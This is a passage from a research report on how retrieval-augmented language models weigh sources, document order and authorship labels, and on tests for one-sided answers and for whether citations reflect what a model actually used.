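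The favoured position also varies. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) found that models favoured the evidence shown first across 1,635 controversial questions. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that summaries of several news articles were closest in meaning to the first article. But in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026), models relied more on whichever claim came directly before the question. Prompt layout may explain some of this disagreement. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), models that reason before answering were again less sensitive to order.

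Ranking can make position look more important than it is, because the most relevant documents usually come first. Randl and colleagues found higher attribution scores for the first documents when they kept the retriever's order, but roughly even scores across positions when they shuffled the documents. In their short prompts, the models seem to have relied on the documents' content rather than their position. Position weights fitted to ranked results can also confuse relevance with position, and rotating the documents through the positions removes this problem.

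### Outlet names and political lean

A model that keeps choosing articles from left-leaning outlets may be responding to the articles' arguments or to the outlets' names. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, separated these two explanations using articles from AllSides, a website that pairs left, centre and right coverage of the same event. They gave twelve models three articles on each of 3,855 events and asked for the one that best met journalistic standards. The models included GPT-4.1 Mini, Phi-4 and several smaller ones.

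Each model did the task with the outlets hidden, with them shown, and with the labels swapped between left and right, left and centre, or centre and right. The researchers also balanced the order of the articles across all possible arrangements.

Showing the models each article's outlet changed their choices substantially, and swapping the outlet labels changed them again. Most of the larger models favoured articles labelled as coming from left-leaning or centrist outlets, including right-leaning articles given those labels. Smaller models generally had weaker preferences. Khan and colleagues conclude that the outlet mattered more than the content. They also say the names added to a skew against right-leaning articles, so the names do not account for all of it.

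An evaluator can measure how much outlet names contribute to a skew by comparing a model's choices with the names shown and hidden. Suppose a model chooses left-leaning articles 50% of the time and right-leaning articles 20% of the time with outlets shown, but 38% and 30% with outlets hidden. The gap falls from 30 points to 8, so the names account for 22 points. An evaluator who always showed the outlets would attribute all 30 points to the model's politics. Khan and colleagues argue that some earlier findings of a left-leaning skew in news recommendations partly reflect trust in particular outlets.

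The model's task was to pick an article, and the question about journalistic standards prompts it to consider reputation. Source names may have less effect on a generator that writes an answer from all three articles. Testing that requires making the same swaps and measuring which way the written answer leans.

### Preferred sources and better items

A search agent chooses among real items that differ in more than their source. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested twelve models as agents on 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for accommodation and 2,536 for scholarly papers. The agents searched the web and selected from up to ten results at a time.

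A judge that could not see the sources checked which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then paired results that came from different sources but met exactly the same requirements. They rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position, and compared the two results in each pair when they held the same position in separate runs.

Some sources face stronger competition than others, so raw selection rates are not comparable. Song and colleagues therefore used a Bradley–Terry model, which rates sources from paired comparisons much as a chess rating allows for the strength of a player's opponents. The preference score of a source with rating β is

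τ = (e^β − 1) ÷ (e^β + 1 + ν·e^(β/2))

An average source has β = 0, and ν reflects how often the agent selects both items or neither. When ν = 3, a source with β = 0.5 has a τ of about 0.10, so the agent would select its items about 10 percentage points more often than items from an average source.

Every agent favoured some sources and avoided others in all three domains. Among the four most common sources in each domain, 110 of the 144 combinations of model and source showed a significant preference. The median score was 15 points for preferred sources and −18 for avoided ones. Preferences were also largely similar across models. All twelve favoured Walmart, and ten favoured Booking.com.

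The researchers then compared pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other, counting only cases where the agent selected exactly one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred source and the better one from an avoided source, the agent selected the worse item a median of 68% of the time across models and domains. When the sources were swapped, it selected the worse item 2% of the time. When both sources were neutral, it did so 19% of the time, which is the baseline for ordinary mistakes and for qualities the judge did not measure.

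Items from a preferred source may have other advantages, such as clearer descriptions, so the 68% figure does not isolate the effect of the name. Song and colleagues tested the name in two further experiments. In the first, restoring masked source names and URLs raised the scores of preferred sources by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of avoided sources by 5.9. For nine of the eleven models compared, the URL alone produced over 80% of the change, so removing the publisher's name from the text but keeping the link would leave most of the effect in place.

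In the second experiment, they swapped the sources of two matched items, kept the text the same and tried the items in both orders. In every domain, every model selected the same item more often when it was attributed to a preferred source. The increase ranged from 19.2 to 64.7 points for products, 2.5 to 24.1 for accommodation and 8.8 to 21.4 for papers. Three of the twelve accommodation results were not statistically significant.

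### How training can create a source preference

Song and colleagues also showed how such a preference could arise. They invented pairs of shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, and trained three small models on 5,000 choices between a better and a worse product. The reward depended only on which product met the request better. In one version of the training data, the better product came from the first shop in 80% of the pairs.

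After training, when products met the request equally well, the models chose the first shop's product 70.1% to 75.1% of the time, up from about 50% before training. When the first shop had the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, they chose it 24.5% to 28.5% of the time. When it had the better product in half the pairs, the rate stayed near 50%.

Training on balanced data also reduced an existing preference. The three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 53.7% to 62.7% of equal pairs before training and in 49.7% to 51.9% after. These results show that rewarding good choices can produce a source preference as a side effect, but not that commercial models acquired their preferences this way.

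### Why one instruction failed and another helped

Khan and colleagues tried to remove the preference by instructing the model to ignore preconceived notions about news sources and to judge only whether an article was well-rounded and backed by evidence. The instruction had little effect, and in some cases the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets grew. In their view, such an instruction does not override the trust a model has learned to place in a source.

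Instructions that named a specific goal worked better than the instruction to ignore reputation. When the same researchers asked GPT-4.1 Nano to choose a seller on Amazon, telling it to prioritize price raised how often it chose the cheapest offer from 48.4% to 70%. The model could look up the price in the prompt, whereas the instruction to ignore reputation gave it no new information to use.

Song and colleagues' experiments with missing information support this explanation. When a request mentioned a price but the product description did not, agents sometimes justified choosing a preferred source by reasoning that it was usually cheap. The researchers tried three remedies on five models, using pairs of products that met the same requirements. They added the same suitable price to both products, told the model that the URL had no relation to the price, or told it that the avoided retailer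 usually sold cheap products. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred source's product, where 50% would mean no preference.

| Model | No remedy | Same price added | Told URL is unrelated to price | Told avoided retailer is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
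| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Telling the models to ignore a link between source and price had almost no effect, much like the instruction about news outlets. Giving them an opposing belief reduced the preference in all five, but only GPT-5.4 nano came close to 50%. The instruction about the URL concerned only price, so the models could still favour a retailer for its delivery or returns.

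The instruction that helped has a serious drawback, because the avoided retailer may not be cheap. The instruction also requires knowing in advance which source the model avoids. In a system that answers political questions, the equivalent would be telling the model that a distrusted newspaper is usually accurate, which could introduce a new bias. Adding the missing facts is safer. For the minimum wage documents, those might be each study's sample size, dates and method, which would give the model less reason to infer quality from the publisher.

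### Stated human or machine authorship

A label can affect citations even if it doesn't indicate expertise. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) told three models whether a human or a language model had written each document. Adding this information changed the quality of the models' citations by 3% to 18%.

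The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4. For each question, only one of the retrieved documents contained the answer. The researchers measured precision, the share of cited documents that were relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that were cited. They had Llama 3 rewrite the documents to produce machine-written versions with the same content.

In the cleanest comparison, all the documents had the same true origin and only the labels differed. Abolghasemi and colleagues labelled the relevant document as human-written and the others as machine-written, then reversed the labels. Across three models and two sets of 500 questions, precision was 3.3 to 14.6 points higher when the relevant document had the human label, whether humans or machines had actually written the documents. For example, on one set with human-written documents, Llama 3's precision was 57.4% when the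 relevant document had the human label and 45.7% when it had the machine label.

Answer accuracy changed much less, from 78.4% to 80.8% in the same example. The label therefore affected the model's choice of citation more than its answers, and a label-swap test should measure both. All three models are old, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

This preference can coexist with some retrievers' preference for machine-written text, because those retrievers respond to wording, while the generators here responded to a label. A system that displays authorship could therefore retrieve more machine-written documents and then cite them less.

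### When trust in a source is reasonable

A reader who trusts *The New England Journal of Medicine* more than an anonymous post is using evidence. An article's text doesn't show whether its author made up the data, but the publisher's record helps readers judge how likely that is. On this view, a model that ignored sources would be easier to deceive. Song and colleagues' results offer some support, since sources whose items met users' requirements more often also tended to have higher preference scores.

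Suppose newspaper P is right about 90% of disputed facts and newspaper Q about 80%, their errors are independent, and they contradict each other on a yes-or-no question. The odds that P is right are 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, or 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. If the texts are otherwise equally convincing, the best guess is to believe P every time. A large effect in a label-swap test with equal texts therefore doesn't by itself show bias.

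Trust in a source becomes unreasonable if better evidence cannot overcome it. Suppose Q's article includes an official table that is five times as likely to appear if Q is right. The odds now favour Q by 5 to 2.25, and a reasonable reader would switch to Q. An evaluator can test this by gradually strengthening the evidence in the less trusted document and recording when the answer changes. Song and colleagues' 68% suggests that agents often give the source too much weight. However, the judge saw only titles and short descriptions, so some of the "worse" items may have met a requirement that was not listed there. Adding the missing price reduced the preference in all five models but did not remove it.

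How much trust a source deserves also depends on the topic. Khan and colleagues found that models chose papers labelled with *The New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time in medicine but only 19% of the time in computer vision, which fits the journal's expertise. Other results are harder to defend. In computational linguistics, *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, ranked above a specialist workshop on machine translation.

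The way a source is identified should not affect a model's preference if the facts are the same. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it was identified by name, but in 53% when it was identified by its X handle. Some models also treated a source's founding year differently from its age in years. Failing to recognize a handle is an understandable mistake, but it means that formatting can change how much weight a model gives a source, and an impostor could exploit that with a familiar-looking name.

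Schuster and colleagues tested whether a document's source affects how much weight models give it. They used invented facts and sources so the models could not rely on memory, and measured how much adding the sources changed the probability of an answer, with the documents in both orders. Most models gave the most weight to government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users.

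This ranking reversed when a social media user's table appeared twice, with all 13 models favouring it over the government's. Attributing the table to two different users had a similar effect if each had a separate copy, but not if a single copy named both, so the models were responding mainly to repeated text. Instructing them to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Naphade found a related pattern with real web pages, where paraphrases of one document changed a model's answer in 70% to 77% of cases, compared with 63% to 68% for distinct documents. When answers did change, however, it took fewer distinct documents than paraphrases on average.

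Models may also use direct information about reliability poorly. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), most models resolved conflicts less accurately when the cue was a source's stated reliability than when the cue was its recency.

Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but they note that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalized people may be more credible about their own circumstances. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences they found are desirable. A political test therefore needs an outside standard, such as how often each outlet has had to correct its factual reporting. The evaluator can then swap the names of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with similar records. If the swap moves the answers towards one side, the outlets' accuracy does not explain the shift.

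Even a perfect record of accuracy supports only an outlet's factual claims, such as a newspaper's figure for jobs lost after a minimum wage increase. It does not settle whether those losses matter more than higher incomes, so it cannot justify an answer that leaves out one side's argument.

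## Testing the writing step with the evidence held fixed

A generator can receive matched documents from both sides and still write a one-sided answer. To detect this, an evaluator keeps the context fixed and compares the claims in the answer with those in the context.

### One context and two answers

Suppose a city has raised its minimum wage and the context contains four documents of equal length:

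- A is a study of the city in which restaurant employment fell by 2% after the increase (side 1).
- B is a survey of 200 shop owners, a fifth of whom had cut their opening hours (side 1).
- C is a study of the same city in which the incomes of low-paid workers rose by 6% (side 2).
- D is a survey of 200 workers, a fifth of whom had stopped looking for another job (side 2).

A balanced answer might read:

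> In studies of one city, restaurant employment fell by 2% after the increase and the incomes of low-paid workers rose by 6%. In two small surveys, a fifth of workers had stopped looking for another job and a fifth of shop owners had cut their opening hours. This evidence does not settle whether the gains outweigh the losses.

A skewed answer to the same question might read:

> The increase raised the incomes of low-paid workers by 6% and persuaded a fifth of workers to stay in their jobs. One study of a single city suggests that restaurant employment may have dipped. Overall, the increase has been good for the city.

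The skewed answer leaves out the shorter opening hours, puts side 2 first, and gives it more space. It mentions that A covers a single city but presents C's result as a fact, even though C also covers a single city. It ends with a verdict that none of the four documents supports.

Some of these features mean little in a single answer. Every answer has to start with one side, so the order is skewed only if the same side comes first across many questions.

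### Comparing claims and their certainty

The test has four steps:

1. Build a balanced context from documents matched in length, date and quality of evidence, and rotate their order between runs.
2. List the claims in each document, with the side each one supports and how certain it is.
3. Generate several answers, split them into claims and match each claim to the list.
4. Compare each side's share of the claims, and their average certainty, in the context and in the answers.

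The table applies this to the example. Certainty is 3 for a claim stated as a plain fact, 2 for one presented as the finding of a particular study or survey, and 1 for one expressed with doubt.

| Claim | Side | Context | Balanced answer | Skewed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant employment fell (A) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Shops cut their hours (B) | 1 | 2 | 2 | absent |
| Incomes rose (C) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
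| Workers stopped looking for other jobs (D) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| The increase was good overall | 2 | absent | absent | 3 |

Side 1 has half the claims in the context but only one of the four claims in the skewed answer. Certainty falls from 2 to 1 for side 1 and rises from 2 to 3 for side 2. The evaluator should report the share of claims and the certainty separately, because an answer can include every claim and still cast doubt on only one side's claims.

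*Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) uses two measures that distinguish a single lopsided summary from a systematic preference. Both start with how likely the summary is to cover each document, minus the average for all the documents. The skewed answer covers three of the four documents, an average of 0.75. Side 1's documents average 0.5, 0.25 below the overall average, and side 2's average 1, 0.25 above it. The first measure, Equal Coverage, ignores the signs of these differences and gives 0.25 for this answer. The second, Coverage Parity, combines the differences from all questions before removing the signs. If a generator omits one side 1 document on half the questions and one side 2 document on the other half, Equal Coverage stays at 0.25 but Coverage Parity is zero.

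The scoring also needs checking. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) notes that common summary metrics come from news summarization and had not been validated for summaries of political perspectives. The paper therefore tests metrics on summaries built to include a known selection of key points. An evaluator can test the judge in the same way, by having it score answers like the two above, where the correct result is known.

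Repeating the test with unequal contexts, such as three documents against one, can also expose a generator that always gives each side half the answer, which would pass a test that used only balanced contexts. In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) found that models up to GPT-4 responded too strongly to the order of their inputs and too weakly to the proportion of positive and negative inputs.

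### Results with balanced and conflicting documents

Yang and colleagues ran a similar test while studying defences against one-sided documents. For each of their 210 questions, they aimed to give Claude Opus 4.8 two documents in favour, two against and one neutral. They ran the test on eight collections, four with documents added in favour and four with documents added against. The answers leaned in favour every time, by 0.010 to 0.153 on the signed scale. Only the largest lean was clearly different from zero, and all eight tests used the same questions, so this is weak evidence of a consistent preference.

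Some contexts were not truly balanced because the classifier that sorted the documents made mistakes. In the two tests with the most added documents, it mislabelled at least one of the five documents for 31% and 23% of the questions. For the remaining questions, the answers still leaned in favour by 0.137 and 0.094, although the second figure is compatible with zero.

Yang and colleagues did not trace the cause of the lean that remained after balancing, but they suggest it could come from the model's own lean, the judge's scoring or differences in style between the added documents. The model's own lean may be a tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested five models without documents on 107 disputed issues, and each model chose the "pro" position more often than the "con" position on 58% to 79% of the issues. An evaluator can test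 for this tendency by reversing half the questions, for example by asking whether a city should abolish its minimum wage instead of whether it should keep it.

Triedman and Shmatikov also gave models human-written arguments in balanced, three-to-one and one-sided sets. They used six neutral prompts, randomized the order of the arguments and ran each prompt 15 times. The models' verdicts often did not follow the number of arguments on each side. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. When the set also included one argument in favour, it opposed the law in only 6.7% of answers. For eight of the nine models, a single opposing argument shifted the stance by more than 50% on at least one issue.

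These prompts required the model to choose a side, so the results show how a verdict can change but not which claims a longer answer would include. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) studied longer texts in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, having 13 open models summarize left, centre and right articles about the same news event. The summaries under-represented centrist views and over-represented partisan ones, and changing the order of the articles made no significant difference. The researchers also compared the summaries with the articles for sentiment towards the most frequently named people and organizations. None of their remedies, including four special prompts and having a model pick the fairest summary, fixed the differences in sentiment.

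The result for centrist views is less certain. One of the measures compares publisher ratings of the articles with a text classifier's scores for the summary, so a classifier that rarely recognizes centrist writing could produce a similar result. Scoring the articles with the same classifier would test for this.

Even a technical setting such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each next word, can change the wording of an answer. In *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026) tested four models at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, keeping the prompts and the retrieval method the same. The system drew on about 1,100 research articles on COVID-19, some of which promoted treatments that health agencies had not approved. For each question, it retrieved articles from only one ideological position,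 and the researchers measured how closely the answers resembled texts representing that position.

The resemblance was generally lowest at a temperature of 0.1. With an ordinary prompt, it rose steadily as the temperature increased to 0.9. With a prompt that also described the ideology, it peaked at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature had a statistically significant effect on all three measures of similarity, but the effect could be small. For example, on the measure based on meaning, Qwen2.5 scored above 0.85 at every temperature and peaked at 0.864. Describing the ideology in the prompt had a larger effect than changing the temperature.

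This experiment did not test whether temperature makes a model favour one side of a balanced context, because every context was one-sided. Similarity scores can also rise when an answer repeats technical terms from the articles without adopting their position. Evaluators should run the fixed-context test at the temperature the deployed system uses and generate several answers.

### Summarizing each document separately

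In a variant of the test, the model summarizes each document separately and then combines the summaries. The evaluator compares the result with an answer written from all the documents at once.

*MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025) included both methods in a comparison of ways to summarize debates. The researchers used GPT-4 on 290 controversial questions, each with about ten web pages. Both methods had to write three paragraphs of three sentences, cite their sources and use as many documents as possible. The researchers measured how unevenly the cited documents were split between "yes" and "no", with zero meaning an equal split.

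| Method | Documents cited | Imbalance, whole summary | Imbalance, single paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents in one prompt | 52% | 0.205 | 0.382 |
| Separate summaries, then combined | 82% | 0.096 | 0.314 |

Separate summaries more than halved the imbalance of the whole text but reduced it much less within paragraphs. A summary can therefore be balanced overall even when individual paragraphs mostly present one side. A second set of 183 debates gave similar results. Citations are an indirect measure, since a model can cite a document without using it. This version of GPT-4 is also old.

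The separate summaries also show where a claim disappears. In the minimum wage example, suppose the one-step answer omits the shorter opening hours in B.

- If the summary of B also omits them, the model loses the claim even when no other document competes with it.
- If the summary of B includes them but the combined answer does not, the model loses the claim when it combines the summaries.
- If they appear in both the summary of B and the combined answer, the model can report the claim, and the omission depends on its reading all the full documents together.

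The last result suggests a problem with weighting, but the two methods also differ in other ways. Summarizing each document separately guarantees it some space, shortens the text the model has to combine, and gives the model an extra chance to find each claim. A fairer comparison would also include a one-step prompt that tells the model to list every document's main claims before answering.

### The fairness gap between retrieval and generation

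*Measuring the Fairness Gap Between Retrieval and Generation in RAG Systems* (Avula, Lee and colleagues, SIGIR 2025) measured how fairness changes between retrieval and the answer without requiring a balanced context. The researchers wrote eight open-ended questions about each of 46 topics, 368 in total, such as what had shaped a topic or how it might develop. They tested two retrieval methods, contexts of 8, 16 and 32 passages, and several Llama and Mistral models.

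They measured how much exposure the passages gave to groups defined by gender and geography, then compared it with a target. Half of the target came from the relevant documents. The other half came from the world's population for geography and from equal shares for gender. The unfairness score is the squared distance between the exposure and the target, so zero is ideal.

Avula and colleagues weighted each passage in the retrieved list by its rank. For the answer, they weighted each passage by how many sentences it supported and how central those sentences were, measured by their similarity to the rest of the answer. They scaled both sets of weights to the same total.

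The answers were significantly less fair than the retrieved passages at all three context sizes, although the gap narrowed as the context grew. The unfairness of the passages strongly predicted that of the answers. Each 0.01 increase in passage unfairness was associated with an increase in answer unfairness of 0.0097 with 8 passages, 0.0080 with 16 and 0.0077 with 32. Larger models generally gave fairer answers from the same passages.

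These slopes are not comparable with the sensitivity s, because the score is a squared distance and does not show which group an answer favours. An answer can switch from favouring one group to favouring another without changing its score.

Part of the gap may also arise because answers use fewer passages than the retriever supplies. If eight passages are evenly split between two groups and an answer draws equally on three of them, it must favour one group by at least two to one. Across many questions these imbalances could cancel out, but each one still increases the unfairness score. Comparing the answers with random selections of the same number of passages would show how much of the gap comes from this.

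The answer's weights reflect both how much each passage influenced the answer and how the model writes. If an answer spends three sentences on one passage and one on another, the first passage gets more weight even if both affected the conclusion equally. A sentence that disagrees with the rest of the answer may also count for less because it is less similar to the other sentences. The gap therefore measures the combined effect of weighting and synthesis.

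### What an audit of finished answers can show

Outsiders usually cannot hold a commercial system's context fixed, so they audit its finished answers. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine configurations of public AI search and deep research systems, with results as of August 2025. Of these, 168 were debate questions, many of them leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A language model labeled each statement in an answer as agreeing with the question's premise, disagreeing with it or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it included at least one agreeing and one disagreeing statement.

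| Deep research system | One-sided answers | Statements per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 141.6 |
| YouChat | 63.1% | 52.7 |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 30.1 |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 23.9 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 36.7 |

The definition is lenient because one opposing statement is enough to pass. Longer answers have more chances to include one, which may help explain GPT-5's lower rate. The statement counts are averages over all 303 questions, so they are only a rough guide to the length of the debate answers.

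GPT-5's deep research mode mostly gave reasons for a ban on bottled water when asked why it should be banned, and mostly gave reasons against a ban when asked why it should not. Such one-sided answers are a risk for users who ask leading questions, but the bias could have arisen in selection, weighting or synthesis. Even a system that used pages from both sides might reasonably respond to a "why" question with only the case the user asked for.

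The audit could not identify the stage where bias entered because it recorded the answer, its citations and the listed sources, but not the searches or everything the model read. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues collected the text of most listed sources to check whether it supported the answer's statements. An auditor could also label which side each source takes. If the sources cover both sides and the answer covers only one, the skew probably arose after the sources were selected. If the sources are one-sided too, the cause remains unclear because the system may list only the pages it chose to use.

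Another indirect clue comes from *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), which compared chatbot answers with search results about the 2024 US presidential election. The political issues in answers from Microsoft's Copilot, which could search the web, closely resembled those in results from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. This is consistent with the skew or balance in Copilot's answers coming from search. However, the US part of the study had only 77 chatbot answers, and a model trained on similar news could produce the same mix of issues without searching. A direct test would give Copilot a different set of pages and check whether its answers changed.

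### Whether weighting and synthesis can be separated

In the skewed minimum wage answer, restaurant employment "may have dipped". The model may have given little weight to study A and reported that judgement accurately, or it may have given the study full weight and then worded the finding too cautiously. Both cases produce the same sentence, and attribution scores and label swaps cannot distinguish them.

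The two stages can be separated by assigning them to different components. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) did this for film reviews in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. One model turned each review into a list of opinions, such as a positive view of the plot and a negative view of the pacing. A mathematical rule then found the overall set of opinions that disagreed least with the individual reviews. Finally, a language model put the result into words but did not choose which opinions to include.

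Some models, including GPT-5, did well when they had to weigh the reviews while writing, but smaller or differently trained ones did much worse. Results were consistently strong across models when the rule did the weighing instead, even with simple prompts. This suggests that the weaker models had more trouble combining conflicting opinions than wording them. It does not show how a model divides the work internally when it does both in one pass. Film reviews are also easier to reduce to positive and negative opinions than research on the minimum wage.

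An evaluator can adapt this approach to test each task separately. To test synthesis, they give the model the claims from the table, with the certainty of each, and ask it to include them all. If the answer still casts doubt only on side 1, the bias comes from the wording, because the claims and their certainty were already fixed. To test weighting, they give the model the full documents and ask only for a list of the claims it would include and their certainty. The model still has to write this list, but the fixed format leaves less room for tone and order to vary.

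Rewriting a single text tests synthesis almost in isolation, because the model has no other documents to weigh. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) compares human-written texts with versions generated by language models. When the stance changed between "in favour" and "against", it disproportionately moved towards the model's own lean on the topic. Writing can therefore introduce a skew even when a model has only one source, although the model may also have given some of the text's sentences more weight than others.

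These separate tests may not reproduce the original skew. A model might list the claims fairly and write fairly from a list, yet produce a skewed answer when it does both together, because weighting and synthesis can interact just as retrieval and the generator can. In Yang and colleagues' test with the largest remaining lean, adding an instruction to weigh both sides' strongest evidence equally and to reflect genuine disagreement reduced the lean from 0.153 to 0.024. The documents were the same, so the change came from the generator, but the instruction covered both weighing the evidence and writing about it. Without separate tests of weighing and writing, the evaluator can report only a single effect for the generator.

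## Checking whether citations show what the model used

An outside auditor usually can't change a system's documents or prompt, but can read its citations. Reading them takes only one run of the system, whereas context attribution takes many. If an answer about the minimum wage cites four studies of incomes and one of jobs, the auditor might conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the model relied mostly on the income studies.

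The conclusion holds only if the model based each sentence on the document it cites. Suppose a model learned in training that raising the minimum wage raises incomes. It could write this from memory and then cite whichever retrieved study supports it. Replacing the income studies might then change the citations without changing the answer's bias. The auditor would have blamed the documents, or the weight the model gave them, for a bias that came from training.

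Users may draw the same conclusion. In a large experiment described in *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026), links increased people's trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if the document was also in the context and causally affected the statement. The paper uses the term "post-rationalization" for cases where a model answers from memory and then finds a document that agrees.

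Their example is a question about the capital of Germany. One document states that Berlin is the capital, and another praises Berlin's night life. A model can answer "Berlin" and cite the first document whether it took the answer from that document or from its training. The output is identical in both cases, so reading it cannot show which source the model used. A model that merely matches words could also cite the night-life document, which would be incorrect as well as unfaithful.

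Researchers do not use these terms consistently. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) calls a citation faithful if the source supports the claim, which this report calls correctness. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports a "citation faithfulness" of 0.417 for GPT-5.5 and 0.758 for a pipeline that corrects its citations, and interprets the low score as a sign that GPT-5.5 relied little on the passages it cited. That is plausible, because a claim the cited passage doesn't support probably came from somewhere else. But the pipeline's higher score does not show that it used its sources, since adding a supporting citation after the claim was written would also raise the score.

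### What entailment checkers measure

An evaluator scores correctness by splitting the answer into statements and pairing each one with the passage it cites. A model trained to recognize entailment, or a general language model, then checks whether the passage supports the statement. Citation recall is the share of statements supported by their citations, and citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement.

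These checks find many real faults. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the citations led to pages on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. GPT-5.4 scored 100%, 94% and 48% on the three measures. The strict scoring may make the citations look worse than they are. An uncertain verdict counts as a failure, and a citation at the end of a passage also counts for the uncited sentences before it, even if it applies only to the last sentence.

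Entailment checks can also show where a claim lost its source. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compared the output of each component of a research system with its input. In Nvidia's AI-Q, they traced 84.7% of the citation errors in the final reports to the component that assembles the report. Their automatic verdicts matched human verdicts on 76% of 50 sentences.

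An evaluator can look for bias by calculating the support rate separately for each side's claims. If the cited pages support 80% of the claims about job losses but only 50% of the claims about incomes, the system goes beyond its sources more often in its claims about incomes.

An entailment checker cannot detect whether the model used the cited passage. If the model states a fact from memory and cites a passage that contains it, the checker correctly marks the claim as supported.

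Abbas and colleagues tested this limit in the experiment where they changed dates throughout the retrieved passages. They asked whether four entailment checkers could identify the answers that six models had given from memory. The checkers averaged 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers explain that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. This doesn't fit their own test, because they had removed the true date from the passages. Qwen2.5 7B gave 35 answers from memory, and none of the passages it cited for them contained the date in the answer. The checkers should have detected the mismatch, so the result mainly shows that they miss a wrong date in an otherwise matching passage. In ordinary use, the passages usually contain the true date, so even a perfect checker would find no mismatch.

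### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that adding irrelevant text to the context should not change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same. Applied to the minimum wage, their test has four steps:

1. Ask the question and record the answer. Suppose the model writes that the incomes of low-paid workers rose by 6% and cites passage 3.
2. Copy a few words of that sentence, such as "incomes of low-paid workers", to the end of a passage that the model did not cite, such as passage 5, which is about parking fees.
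3. Ask again with the same prompt and otherwise the same passages.
4. Check whether the sentence about incomes now cites passage 5.

Passage 3 is still in the context and still contains the finding. If the citation moves anyway, the model chose it by matching words.

Wallat and colleagues ran the test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, and the model read five passages for each. The copied statements were short, such as "Emperor penguin". When the researchers planted them in random documents, the model cited those documents in 116 of 936 cases, or 12%. The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

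They present this as evidence from one model and call for tests on others. They also didn't run the model on the same documents without the planted words, so each rate could include citations the model would have given anyway.

### A control without planted words

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added that control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They gave Qwen2.5 7B about 500 questions from each of four datasets, with five passages per question, and required exactly one citation per sentence. They planted the four consecutive words with the most letters from each cited sentence.

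In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

For each of the three types of passage, they subtracted the citation rate without planted words from the rate with planted words. The table shows these differences, along with the rate before subtraction for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere.

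| Dataset | Retrieved but uncited passage | Passage from another question | Passage cited elsewhere, before subtraction | Passage cited elsewhere, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.8% | 84.1% | −15.9 points |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% | 78.9% | −21.1 points |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% | 82.0% | −18.0 points |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% | 89.6% | −10.4 points |

For retrieved but uncited passages, the control rate is zero by design. Deleting the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model repeats its original answer because it always chooses the most likely next word in this experiment. The planted words therefore account for the whole rate.

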